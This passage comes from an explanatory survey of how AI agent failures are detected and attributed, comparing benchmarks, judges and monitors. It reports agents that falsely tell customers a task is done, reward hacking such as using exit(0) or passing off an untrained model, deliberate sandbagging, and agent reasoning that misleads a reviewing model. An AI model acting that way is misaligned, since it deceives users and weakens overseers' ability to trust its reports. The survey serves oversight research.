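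ErrorProbe can also store confirmed error patterns and use them on later cases. Li, Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that it has difficulty with silent failures, because it can only trace backwards from a visible anomaly.

The table shows how step accuracy on Who&When has developed. AgenTracer is a small model trained specifically for attribution.

| Date | System | Underlying model | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
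|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Step by step, correct answer given | GPT-4o | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| September 2025 | AgenTracer | its own, 8 billion parameters | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| February 2026 | CHIEF, rerun by Rafi and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.0% | 10.3% |
| February 2026 | CHIEF, rerun by Rafi and colleagues | MiniMax 2.5 | 37.3% | 17.0% |
| June 2026 | FALAT | DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% |
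| June 2026 | FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% |
| July 2026 | Single prompt, run for comparison with ErrorProbe | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.3% | 13.8% |
| July 2026 | ErrorProbe without memory | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.7% | 27.6% |
| July 2026 | ErrorProbe with memory | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.5% | 29.3% |

The fairest comparisons are between systems that the same researchers ran on the same model. FALAT beat CHIEF on all three models Rafi and colleagues tried, by 8 to 15 points on the algorithm-generated part and 8 to 19 points on the hand-crafted part. ErrorProbe without memory beat a single prompt to the same Claude model by 17 and 14 points on those two parts. With GPT-OSS 120B, the gains were 11 and 9 points.

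FALAT's two main scores, 46.0% and 29.1%, come from different underlying models, so no single version achieved both. Rafi and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using GPT-5.4 Mini. Removing the layered summaries lowered step accuracy by 10.3 points on the algorithm-generated part and 5.0 on the hand-crafted part. Removing the initial description of how to solve the task lowered it by 5.5 points on the algorithm-generated part but hardly changed it on the hand-crafted part.

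ErrorProbe's 58.7% does not show that its method is better than FALAT's, because the two systems ran on different models and received different information about the failure. ErrorProbe's version with memory also learns from earlier cases in the test, whereas FALAT treats every run separately. With Claude, though, the memory added only one correct answer in each part.

ErrorProbe's agent scores are even harder to compare. On the algorithm-generated part, the version without memory named the right step in 58.7% of runs but the right agent in only 49.2%. Only one agent acts at each step, so the right step also identifies the right agent. ErrorProbe must therefore have given the right step with a wrong or missing agent in at least 9.5% of runs. In one published example, the version without memory returned a step with an "unknown" agent.

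Much of the progress since 2025 probably comes from better models. Given the whole log in a single prompt, GPT-4o found the right step in about 13% of algorithm-generated runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 41.3%. The table includes none of the leading models of late 2026, which may do better still. But on the hand-crafted part, even the newer systems name the wrong step in about 70% of runs.

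### Can a failure have several causes?

All of these scores depend on the assumption that a failure has one correct label, which *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes. Suppose an agent starts a task by writing code and never searches the web. An analyst who would have begun with a search may blame that first step. Another may accept the plan and blame a later bug in the code. Both answers are reasonable, but a benchmark with one label counts one of them as wrong.

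The MP-Bench benchmark contains 289 logs from the same two agent systems as Who&When. Three annotators with experience in AI engineering marked every step independently. For each step they thought had helped cause the failure, they wrote the reason and what the agent should have done. They did not have to agree.

Of the steps that at least one annotator marked, all three annotators marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%. These shares imply that when one annotator marked a step, a given other annotator also marked it about 48% of the time.

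The figures show that people often disagree, but not that each of them has a defensible view, since an annotator can overlook a mistake or misread a log. The annotators could also mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict annotator and a lenient one would disagree even if they would have chosen the same decisive step. Still, Who&When's single label is hard to trust when one expert's choice is so hard for another to reproduce.

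MP-Bench replaces the single label with a ranking of steps by how many annotators marked them. The model under test analyses each log three times, and MP-Bench ranks the steps by how often the model named them. The score, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), compares the two rankings and gives most weight to the top positions. It divides the importance of the step in position *k* of the model's ranking by log₂(*k* + 1), adds up the results, and divides the total by the total for a perfect ranking.

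For example, three annotators might mark step A, two might mark step B and one might mark step C. The perfect ranking, A, B, C, gives a sum of 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.76. If the model ranks them B, A, C, the sum is 2/1 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.39, and the nDCG is 4.39/4.76 = 0.92. Under Who&When's rules, a model that named B instead of A would score zero for the step.

The order of the models depends on the kind of agent system and the version of the score. The "top five" columns count only the first five steps in the ranking of steps and give extra weight to those that all annotators marked. The "full ranking" column counts every step and weights each by the share of annotators who marked it.

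| Model | Hand-crafted, top five | Hand-crafted, full ranking | Algorithm-generated, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.440 | 0.571 | 0.789 |
| o3-mini | 0.437 | 0.444 | 0.394 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.431 | 0.496 | 0.676 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.425 | 0.541 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.375 | 0.553 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.294 | 0.389 | 0.668 |
| Random | 0.128 | 0.223 | 0.315 |

GPT-5.1 moves from fifth to second place on the same hand-crafted logs when the score changes. o3-mini is second on those logs by the top-five score but last on the algorithm-generated ones. These shifts make it risky to choose a reviewer from a single ranking of models. Every column uses the annotators' combined ranking, so the results don't show whether the order would change if the models were scored against a single label.

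In and colleagues conclude that the low scores on earlier benchmarks are due to the single label rather than a weakness of the models. Their evidence doesn't separate the two explanations, because compared with the original GPT-4o experiments, MP-Bench changed the labels, the models, the number of attempts and the scoring all at once. Newer models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet also do much better on Who&When's single labels, and nDCG gives generous credit for near misses, as the example shows.

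One run each of GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS 120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 together scored 0.496 on MP-Bench's hand-crafted logs, while three runs of Claude alone scored 0.440. Different models seem to notice different steps, so a developer who wants a list of places to inspect can benefit from using more than one.

### How far a guess by position gets

If the decisive step usually comes last, a reviewer can also score well by always naming the last step, without reading the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (October 2026) tested this rule on SILENT-Bench, its own corpus of airline and retail customer-service runs. The rule was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of failed runs in three groups with Llama agents.

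These high figures come from how the corpus defines a decisive step. The study replays each failed run to find the first action after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right database state. A refund to a stranger would be such an action. But often the agent stops too early, as when agent A never calls the refund tool. No single step then makes success impossible, because the agent could still have made the call later. For these runs, the study labels the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step, which by definition is at or near the end.

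Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In 38 such cases across several agents, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time and random guessing 42%, so position no longer helped. Both figures are high because many runs are very short. In one of the three groups, 14 of the 34 failed runs had only one action, so any rule would pick the right step.

The problem is therefore probably smaller for agents that rarely give up. A decisive step was confirmed in 2.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's failures on retail tasks and 36.4% of its failures on airline tasks. For GPT-4.1 on the newer τ²-Bench, the figures were 63.3% in retail and 87.4% in telecommunications.

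Language models scored low on this corpus partly because they interpreted the task differently from the labels. GPT-4o tended to name an early step, which it identified as the root cause. When Mistral Small 24B was told that the label for an abandoned task marks the point of giving up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% in one group and from 5% to 31% in another. It was still less accurate than the last-step rule in both groups.

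To correct for position, the study subtracts the accuracy of the best positional rule from the accuracy of the method under test:

*positional lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule*

The rules are always naming the first, the middle or the last step. The study chooses the best rule on half of the runs and measures it on the other half, so that the rule gets no credit for having been picked with hindsight. For example, a reviewer might be tested on two benchmarks with 100 failed runs each:

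| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first step | 10% | 14% |
| Always the middle step | 15% | 12% |
| Always the last step | 70% | 9% |
| Reviewer | 65% | 35% |
| Positional lift | −5 points | +21 points |

On X, the reviewer is more accurate, but a developer would do better to look at the last step without consulting the reviewer. On Y, the reviewer finds 21 more decisive steps than the best rule.

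A method can use the content of a run and still have a negative lift. Mistral read the runs but scored below the last-step rule because it applied a different definition of "decisive". A positive lift shows only that a method did better than these three rules.

The best rules are much less accurate on Who&When than on the Llama runs. Always naming the first step is right in 15.9% of the algorithm-generated runs, and always naming the last is right in 12.1% of the hand-crafted ones. The study applied the correction to ten published results, including those of two other systems, RAFFLES and CORRECT. A method keeps its advantage if the whole 95% interval for its lift is above zero.

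| Part | Method | Step accuracy | Positional lift (95% interval) | Keeps an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-generated | RAFFLES | 51.6% | +35.7 (25 to 46) | yes |
| Algorithm-generated | AgenTracer, correct answer given | 42.9% | +27.0 (16 to 37) | yes |
| Algorithm-generated | CORRECT | 38.1% | +22.2 (12 to 33) | yes |
| Algorithm-generated | AgenTracer, no answer given | 37.3% | +21.4 (11 to 32) | yes |
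| Algorithm-generated | Best original procedure | 25.4% | +9.5 (−1 to 19) | no |
| Hand-crafted | CHIEF | 29.3% | +17.2 (2 to 31) | yes |
| Hand-crafted | RAFFLES | 27.6% | +15.5 (2 to 29) | yes |
| Hand-crafted | AgenTracer | 20.7% | +8.6 (−5 to 21) | no |
| Hand-crafted | CORRECT | 17.2% | +5.1 (−7 to 17) | no |
| Hand-crafted | Best original procedure | 8.6% | −3.4 (−14 to 7) | no |

Six of the ten results keep an advantage, four on the algorithm-generated part and two on the hand-crafted part. The intervals for the two hand-crafted results start only 2 points above zero. One of these, CHIEF's, also depends on its originally reported accuracy of 29.3%. When Rafi and colleagues reran CHIEF with other models, they got 10.3 to 17.0%, and at that accuracy the advantage would not be distinguishable from zero.

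The table doesn't include FALAT or ErrorProbe, but the same subtraction gives their lift. FALAT's best scores give a lift of 30 points on the algorithm-generated part and 17 on the hand-crafted part. ErrorProbe, running on Claude without memory, has a lift of 43 points on the first part and 16 on the second. Both systems would very probably pass too, because their accuracies are at least as high as those of methods that passed on the same runs.

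A rule that always names the second step is right in 26.0% of the algorithm-generated runs, marginally better than the best original procedure with GPT-4o. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT score well above that, as do the best versions of FALAT and ErrorProbe. For the hand-crafted runs, the best fixed choice is the ninth step, which is right in 13.4% of them.

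## Telling a failed run from a successful one

Failure attribution starts with runs already known to have failed. A deployed reviewer first has to pick out the failed runs from a set of finished ones, most of which may be fine. If it passes a failed run, nobody will look for the step that caused the failure. Flagging a sound run leads to a search for a cause that doesn't exist, so any answer will be wrong.

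Investigators of a known incident have an easier start than agent B in the refund example, because they already know there is something to find. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined an attack by a swarm of AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators had to rely on AI to analyse the transcripts and spent roughly $400,000 on it, even though they knew that an attack had taken place.

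### Runs that end politely with the task undone

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* tested detection on 660 runs from SILENT-Bench. Llama 3.1 8B played the customer-service agent, and another model played the customer. A run counts as successful if the database ends in the right state, whatever the agent told the customer. Only 64 of the runs succeeded.

In about nine in ten failures the agent stopped too early, and in the rest it took a harmful action, such as giving a stranger a refund. In one published example, an agent that should have changed a reservation looked up the customer's details and then politely transferred the case to a human, and no tool returned an error.

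A run that ends in a hand-off is hard to judge because the hand-off is sometimes correct. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end with much the same words as a failed one.

In the study, Mistral Small 24B read each run's full transcript and gave a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the run was to have failed. It scored 640 runs at 100 and the other 20 at 0. All 64 successful runs scored 100, so the 20 runs it scored at 0 had all failed.

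The scores were too uniform to rank runs, so the study repeated the test with a yes-or-no question and used the probability the model assigned to "failed" as the score. The model still called 99% of the runs failures. Its AUROC was 0.433, with a 95% interval of 0.358 to 0.501, so it ranked runs no better than chance. On average, it gave successful runs a slightly higher failure probability (0.955) than failed ones (0.937). Calling every run a failure would still have been 90% accurate.

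Several signals that require no judgement did better:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mistral judge | 0.433 |
| Text that differs from that of successful runs | 0.551 |
| Unusual sequences of tools | 0.619 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 |
| Repeated calls or repeated text | 0.670 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Agent's internal activations | 0.787 |

Transcript length is a poor basis for a monitor, though, because a threshold that works for one service could be useless for another. In the airline runs, failing agents worked longer than successful ones, and length had an AUROC of 0.740. In the retail runs, failing agents were slightly quicker, and the AUROC was 0.456.

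The judge's result is weak evidence about language models in general, because the study tested one small model with one prompt and without the task specification or access to the database. The agent was also a small model from 2024, and it succeeded in only a tenth of its runs. Because there were only 64 successes, all the AUROC values are uncertain by several points.

### A detector that reads the agent's activations

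A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. The best detector in the table uses these numbers and doesn't read the transcript at all. It works as follows:

1. Just before each action, it records the activations in the agent's last layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. From the steps of runs known to be successful, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of each of the 4,096 numbers.
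3. For each step of a new run, it measures how many standard deviations each number lies from its mean. It squares these distances, averages them and takes the square root.
4. The largest step score becomes the score of the run.
5. It flags the run if this score is higher than that of, for example, 90% of the successful runs. The operator chooses this percentage and thereby sets the false-alarm rate.

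Suppose an agent had only two activations, with means of 2 and 10 and standard deviations of 1 and 4. A step with the values 4 and 14 is two standard deviations from the first mean and one from the second, so its score is √((2² + 1²)/2) = 1.58. If the run's other two steps score 0.9 and 1.1, the run scores 1.58, the highest of the three.

The detector needs no examples of failure, but someone must confirm a reference set of successful runs. On an earlier set of 165 runs, performance hardly changed when 30% of the supposedly successful runs were actually failures. In the main test, the study left each successful run out of the reference set when scoring it, so the detector could not benefit from having seen it.

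Part of the 0.787 AUROC comes from transcript length, since a run with more steps has more chances to produce one high score. A statistical correction for length lowered the AUROC to 0.679.

The detector is also weaker on failures that leave no visible sign. On the 73 failed and 62 successful airline runs in which no tool returned an error, its AUROC was 0.624, with an interval of 0.523 to 0.720. This means a failed run got a higher score than a successful one in about five of eight pairs. This is probably the most relevant figure for a case like the stale record in the refund example, where every call appears to work.

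The study also tested the detector on arithmetic and financial questions, where a failure is a confident wrong answer. Across seven combinations of a model and a question set, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81. In three of the seven, transcript length distinguished failures from successes at least as well. The detector also requires access to the agent's activations, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

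### Claims of success that the database contradicts

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested larger judges on the narrower problem of detecting false successes, which are failed runs in which the agent tells the customer it has completed the task. For example, one airline agent announced a $686 refund that did not appear in the database.

The runs came from the public leaderboard of τ²-Bench. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, had produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 had failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for typical phrases. Advani counted a run as a false success if the message had a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and none such as "I cannot", and as an honest failure if the reverse was true. The method found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. In a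 check of 200 runs from the first two groups, human labels agreed with the method 91.5% of the time.

The phrases don't show whether the agent did what it claimed. A run could also count as a false success if the agent correctly reports a refund but doesn't make the requested change to the delivery address. That would still mislead the customer about the state of the request, but a reviewer would have to notice an omission rather than a false statement.

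False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. They were common in the airline and retail tasks, at 45 to 48% of failures, but rare in telecommunications, at 3%. The simulated customer in the telecommunications tasks can check the system's state independently, which may discourage false claims. Advani does not treat this explanation as proven, because only one domain works this way and it had just 15 cases.

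Five models then judged a sample of these runs. They had to state whether the agent had completed the task and how confident they were. The AUROC values below compare about 95 false successes with 105 genuine ones. The conditions were:

- **Full:** the whole transcript.
- **No ending:** the transcript without the agent's final message.
- **Checklist:** the whole transcript with five points to verify, such as whether the actions matched the request.
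- **Tools only:** the user's requests, the tool calls and their results, without the agent's own words.
- **Turn by turn:** an instruction to go through the transcript one turn at a time.
- **Task given:** the whole transcript with the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
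| Full | 0.576 | 0.573 | 0.478 | 0.488 | 0.530 |
| No ending | 0.640 | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.521 | 0.534 |
| Checklist | 0.576 | 0.517 | 0.522 | 0.494 | 0.538 |
| Tools only | 0.605 | 0.545 | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.479 |
| Turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.535 | 0.513 | 0.458 | 0.500 |
| Task given | 0.632 | – | – | 0.529 | 0.528 |

No combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. With about 200 runs, an AUROC near 0.6 is uncertain by roughly 0.08 in either direction, so most differences between the conditions could be noise. But the scores are clearly low overall, even for judges that had the list of expected actions.

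The set-up may have hurt the judges' performance. The general instructions were to return only the verdict and the confidence, so models without a separate reasoning phase had little opportunity to work through the transcript. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, didn't do better, but both are from early 2025. Advani also describes cutting tool arguments to 200 characters and tool results to 300 when preparing transcripts for simpler detectors. If the judges read the same shortened text, they may have lacked the evidence they needed, as in the experiments by Ma and colleagues.

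The judges were better at recognising failures that the agent admitted. When Advani compared these honest failures with false successes, the judges gave the honest failure the higher failure score in 70 to 82% of pairs. Since honest failures were the larger group, the same judges would probably have scored above 0.65 if the test had covered all failures. The low scores apply to runs in which the agent claims success, and customers are least likely to report failures in those runs.

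### How much the agent's confidence matters

Advani attributes the judges' mistakes to confident language, which the judges take as evidence that the work is done. The study's experiments suggest that this is only part of the explanation. GPT-4o rewrote the last messages of honest failures as confident claims of success and left the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged the rewritten runs, and each changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases. Removing the last message raised Claude's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640. The judges must therefore have had other difficulties, such as working out from the tool calls what the final state should be.

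A second experiment used AppWorld, the set of simulated apps in which Oh and colleagues tested reviewers of pending actions. The agents there record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. The experiment included only failed runs, and compared those the agents had recorded as "success" with those they had recorded as "fail". Three judges read only the list of calls, and the best AUROC was 0.537. A perfect judge would have called every run a failure and scored 0.5, so the result doesn't show whether the judges could tell failure from success.

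Advani also trained simple classifiers that count words and pairs of words. One of them reached an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-Bench tasks that it had not seen in training. This is less impressive than it looks because the classifier learned from labelled failures, which the judges did not have, and because the labels depend on certain phrases in the last message. Training on transcripts without that message hardly lowered the score in a test with randomly divided runs. The classifier did worse on a service it had not trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.67 when it learned from airline runs and judged retail runs, or the reverse.

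The AUROC limit of 0.65 does not apply to all language models, since GPT-5 reached 0.73 in another benchmark, *AgentHallu*. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.64 there, almost the same as its best score in Advani's test. Both *AgentHallu* figures are for yes-or-no verdicts, where AUROC is the average of the detection rate and the share of sound runs that the reviewer passes. Neither test included the leading models of late 2026.

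### Cheating is easier to catch

Reviewers do much better at catching agents that cheat. In October 2025, METR released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Its labels focus on reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the task or its scoring in a way the designers did not intend, and sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability. In one case of reward hacking, an agent that was supposed to make a training script run faster instead presented the untrained model as the finished product.

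METR asked language models to classify the transcripts that people had reviewed. The best models reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, they caught 80 to 90% of the labelled cases.

The other tests allow a comparison at similar false-alarm rates. Claude's false-alarm rates follow from the precision and detection rates that Advani reports.

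| Test | Reviewer | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MALT: reward hacking and sandbagging | best prompted models | 5% | 80 to 90% |
| τ²-Bench: false success | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 4% | 6% |
| τ²-Bench: false success | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 8% | 13% |
| SILENT-Bench: any failure (165 runs) | activation detector | 5% | 47% |

At these settings, Claude caught hardly more false successes than random flagging would have. The reviewers, agents and tasks all differ between the rows, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the type of misbehaviour. Some differences between the tests still suggest explanations for the gap.

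### What could explain the gap

Reward hacking usually involves an action that is visible in the transcript. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of models that monitor for misbehaviour, mentions earlier work in which GPT-4o looked for signs such as the command "exit(0)" in an agent's code. This command ends a program and reports success, so an agent can use it to avoid the tests it was supposed to pass. A reviewer that understands code can recognise this without knowing the correct solution, but to recognise a wrong refund, it must work out the right one.

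A reviewer checking for reward hacking can also be told more precisely what to look for. The prompt in *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, lists examples such as tampering with tests and exploiting a tool's interface. A customer-service run can fail because of any wrong argument, overlooked rule or missing step, and a short list can't cover them all. Advani's checklist was much more general and brought no clear improvement.

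METR's data collection probably also makes detection easier. METR found natural cases of reward hacking through unusual scores, searches for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and automatic classification, and people then read and confirmed each case. Every positive case was therefore one that a reader could recognise from the transcript, and subtle hacks that nobody noticed are missing. SILENT-Bench and τ²-Bench use the database to determine whether a run failed, so they also include failures that a careful human reader might miss.

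Natural cases are rare in MALT too. The dataset has 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, compared with 1,505 runs in which the researchers had instructed the agent to misbehave or had edited the transcript. The researchers found no natural sandbagging apart from 32 runs in which an agent gave up early, which agents can also do for innocent reasons. All the prompted sandbagging came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that good results on MALT are not enough to show that a monitor would detect real risks.

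Access to the agent's reasoning explains less of the gap than one might expect. Models trained to reason write out their thoughts before they act, and OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that they often state openly that they plan to cheat. One wrote "Let's hack", which makes a reviewer's work easy. But in METR's tests, seeing the reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, because the cheating was also visible in the agent's code or other output. It helped much more with detecting sandbagging, since a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one.

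Reading an agent's reasoning can make a reviewer worse at detecting violations. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review simulated runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. The agent's justifications may have misled the reviewer, or reading the reasoning may have made it less likely to flag runs in general. Comparing the false-alarm rates in the two conditions would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of runs nor a reason for the drop in detection.

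In the test, a much newer reviewer caught about four fifths of violations from the actions alone, which is similar to the rates on MALT. The test doesn't show how well the same model would recognise an honest failure.

A reviewer has less reason to expect the agent's reasoning to help with honest failures. An agent that wrongly believes it has issued a refund has no plan to conceal, so its reasoning will contain the same mistaken belief as its final message. Advani found that before Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely claimed success, it typically wrote at length about why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

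## What raises detection rates: fuller logs, executable checks, trained reviewers

The judges described so far worked mostly from a transcript, a prompt and their general knowledge. Researchers have tried to improve on their results by recording more of each run, using programs to check individual calls and results, and training models for the task. Most of these experiments use only failed runs and measure how well a reviewer finds the cause, so their gains may not carry over to telling failed runs from sound ones.

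### Logs that show what each agent read

A log of a multi-agent run usually records what each agent wrote, but not always what it read. In the refund run, the planner asks for the price of order 4417. Suppose the software that connects the agents cuts this message short, so the lookup agent never receives the number and looks up 4471 instead. A reviewer who sees only the outputs would find a correct request followed by a wrong lookup, and would blame the lookup agent. The lookup agent's input would show that the number never arrived.

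*Seeing the Whole Elephant* measured how much such information helps. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs. Of these, 176 come from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, the two systems behind Who&When. The other 44 come from SWE-Agent, a coding agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate agents. Each trace contains every step's output, any tool logs and the complete input (the task, earlier messages and anything the system added). It also contains system metadata, such as the agents' prompts, their tools and the program code. Who&When lacks both the complete inputs and the metadata.

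The study removed these fields and tested two reviewers, both of which had the correct answer to the task. One read the log in a single prompt, and the other could search the log and open individual fields.

| Information available | Single prompt: agent | Single prompt: step | Searching reviewer: agent | Searching reviewer: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
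| No inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

With full traces, the searching reviewer's step accuracy rose from 17% to 30%. This gain of 13 percentage points is the source of the study's headline result, a relative improvement of up to 76%. Accuracy in naming the agent rose by 12 points, so the study's conclusion that finding the step depends more on full logs holds only in relative terms. The inputs mattered most, since removing only the inputs eliminated 11 points of the searching reviewer's 13-point gain.

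Part of the gain may come from how TraceElephant defines the decisive step. If a later agent was explicitly assigned to catch a mistake and missed it, the missed check counts as the decisive step. In the refund run, the decisive step would move from the lookup agent's step 2 to the payment agent's step 4 if the payment agent was instructed to compare the amount with the receipt. A reviewer can apply this rule only if it knows the agents' instructions, which are in the inputs and metadata. Inputs and metadata might help less on a benchmark where the first mistake is always the decisive step.

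Incomplete logs probably explain some of the low scores on Who&When. According to the study, developers could not reliably find the cause from the outputs alone in at least 21% of its 184 failures. But even with the full trace, the searching reviewer named the wrong step in 70% of TraceElephant's runs. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, perhaps because a bad plan can have no visible effect until much later. Step accuracy there was 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of the run and 52% when it was in the last third.

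TraceElephant also includes the software that produced the runs, so a reviewer can rerun the system from a suspected step and see whether a correction would have helped. Rerunning steps raised average step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more runs out of 220. The gain is surprisingly small for a method that tests almost directly whether a step was decisive. One likely reason is that the reviewer reruns only the steps it already suspects, so the method can't help when it doesn't suspect the right one.

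### Checking a run against rules that a model writes

A fuller log gives the reviewer more evidence but doesn't tell it what to look for. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, therefore have a language model turn the available documentation into specific checks. Their system, AgentRx, looks for the critical step, which they define as the first failure from which the run does not recover. It works as follows:

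1. A converter puts the log into a common format.
2. The model writes general rules based on the tools' schemas, which describe valid arguments and results, and on the operator's policy, if there is one.
3. At each step, the model adds rules that follow from the task and from what has happened so far.
4. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test. A program runs the test if it concerns structured data, and a language model runs it if it requires interpretation.
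5. Every violation goes into a log, with the step number and the evidence.
6. A judge model reads the run and the violation log, then names the critical step and one of nine types of failure. It can overrule a violation if the context shows that the violation did no harm.

In one run, a shop assistant told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a rule to count the available options in the tool's result, and the count did not match the assistant's claim. In the refund example, a rule could require the order number in every refund call to match the customer's. This would catch order 4471 without relying on the judge to detect it.

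Microsoft's announcement, *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, reports 115 annotated failures and improvements over prompting of 23.6 percentage points for finding the critical step and 22.9% for naming the cause. It does not say whether the second improvement is absolute or relative. The revised paper has 170 failures and shows much smaller gains over a judge that receives no added evidence. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy in finding the critical step, averaged over three attempts. The checklist is a set of yes-or-no questions for each type of failure.

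| Source of the failed runs | Number of runs | Judge alone | With violation log | With checklist | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 39.3% |
| Flash (cloud incidents) | 42 | 80.2% | 81.7% | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Magentic-One (web and file tasks) | 44 | 32.6% | 34.1% | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Mixed runs from MAST and Who&When | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 55.6% | 61.5% |

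The violation log alone added about 6 points on average. It added 13 points on τ-bench, or five of the 39 runs. It hardly helped on Flash, where the median run has only three steps and the judge alone already did well. The best result on Flash came from the checklist without the log, although Barke and colleagues also count that as a result for AgentRx.

Even with the best setting for each group, the average gain is only 7 points for finding the critical step and 12 for identifying the type of failure. The 30% gain in the paper's summary is the same 12 points in relative terms. The 75% improvement in finding the step, also claimed in the summary, must be relative too, but it is measured against an adapted version of the earlier Who&When method, not the judge in the table. The 23.6 and 22.9 in the announcement therefore probably come from earlier runs or a weaker baseline.

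The violation log helped most with failures that a rule can identify. On τ-bench, a judge with only the checklist correctly classified 67% of the failures caused by a misread tool output, and all of them when it also had the log. This group has only eight runs, so the exact percentages could easily change.

A real violation can still mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly believed that a PDF had downloaded and planned accordingly. AgentRx instead flagged a safety filter that blocked a request at step 51, and the judge named the filter as the cause. Barke and colleagues offer an optional stage in which a model removes doubtful rules before the judge sees the results, but it would not remove a correct rule about a symptom that appears late in the run.

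AgentRx cost about 18 cents per run in its cheaper setting, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone. Most of the extra cost came from writing the rules. The test included no successful runs, so it doesn't show how often the rules would flag correct work.

### Checking each result as it arrives

AgentRx examines a run after it has failed. *Outcome Monitors* instead checks tool results during the run, using rules that a program derives from earlier, normal results. No language model writes or applies the rules. In the refund shop, the program might learn that:

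- every order record has a price field, and the price is a number;
- the price is always positive;
- the order number in the result is the same as in the call;
- the order status is always one of a few words;
- the total is always the price plus a fixed shipping fee;
- the delivery date is never earlier than the order date.

The program keeps a rule only if it held in every example and had enough examples. It derived 15,041 rules from 400 normal runs within seconds.

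If a result breaks a rule, the monitor passes it on unchanged, with a note naming the broken rule and listing tools the agent could use to recover, such as another source for the same data. The agent can follow or ignore the note. In the refund shop, a negative price would trigger a note. The transposed order number would not, because 4471 appears in both the call and the result. Neither would the stale record, because it was normal when the tool stored it.

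On ToolMaze, the benchmark that Woo and colleagues used for explicit errors, the monitor flagged 79.6% of the quiet faults and 1.39% of the sound results. An earlier version that checked only the format of results caught 55% of the quiet faults and wrongly flagged 18% of the sound results. Kraishan's agents, which had no monitor, caught fewer quiet faults and wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound results, although the tasks and faults were different.

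The notes also helped agents finish their work. Four DeepSeek and Qwen models completed 35 of 320 runs containing a fault (10.9%) without notes and 90 (28.1%) with them. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, went from 5 to 20 of 80. The gain depended on whether the fault interfered with the task. In a test on τ-bench with DeepSeek V4 Flash, notes about an impossible order status raised completions from 6 to 20 out of 50, but the model completed 35 of 50 runs with or without notes about payments that didn't add up.

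The study varied the note's content on 114 pairs of runs to find out which part mattered. Agents given the note without the list of recovery tools did no better than agents given no note. Restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. Replacing the description of the fault with a general warning had no measurable effect. The study concludes that the list caused the improvement. This fits Kraishan's finding that agents that noticed a fault did not recover more often overall, since an agent can notice a fault without knowing what else to try.

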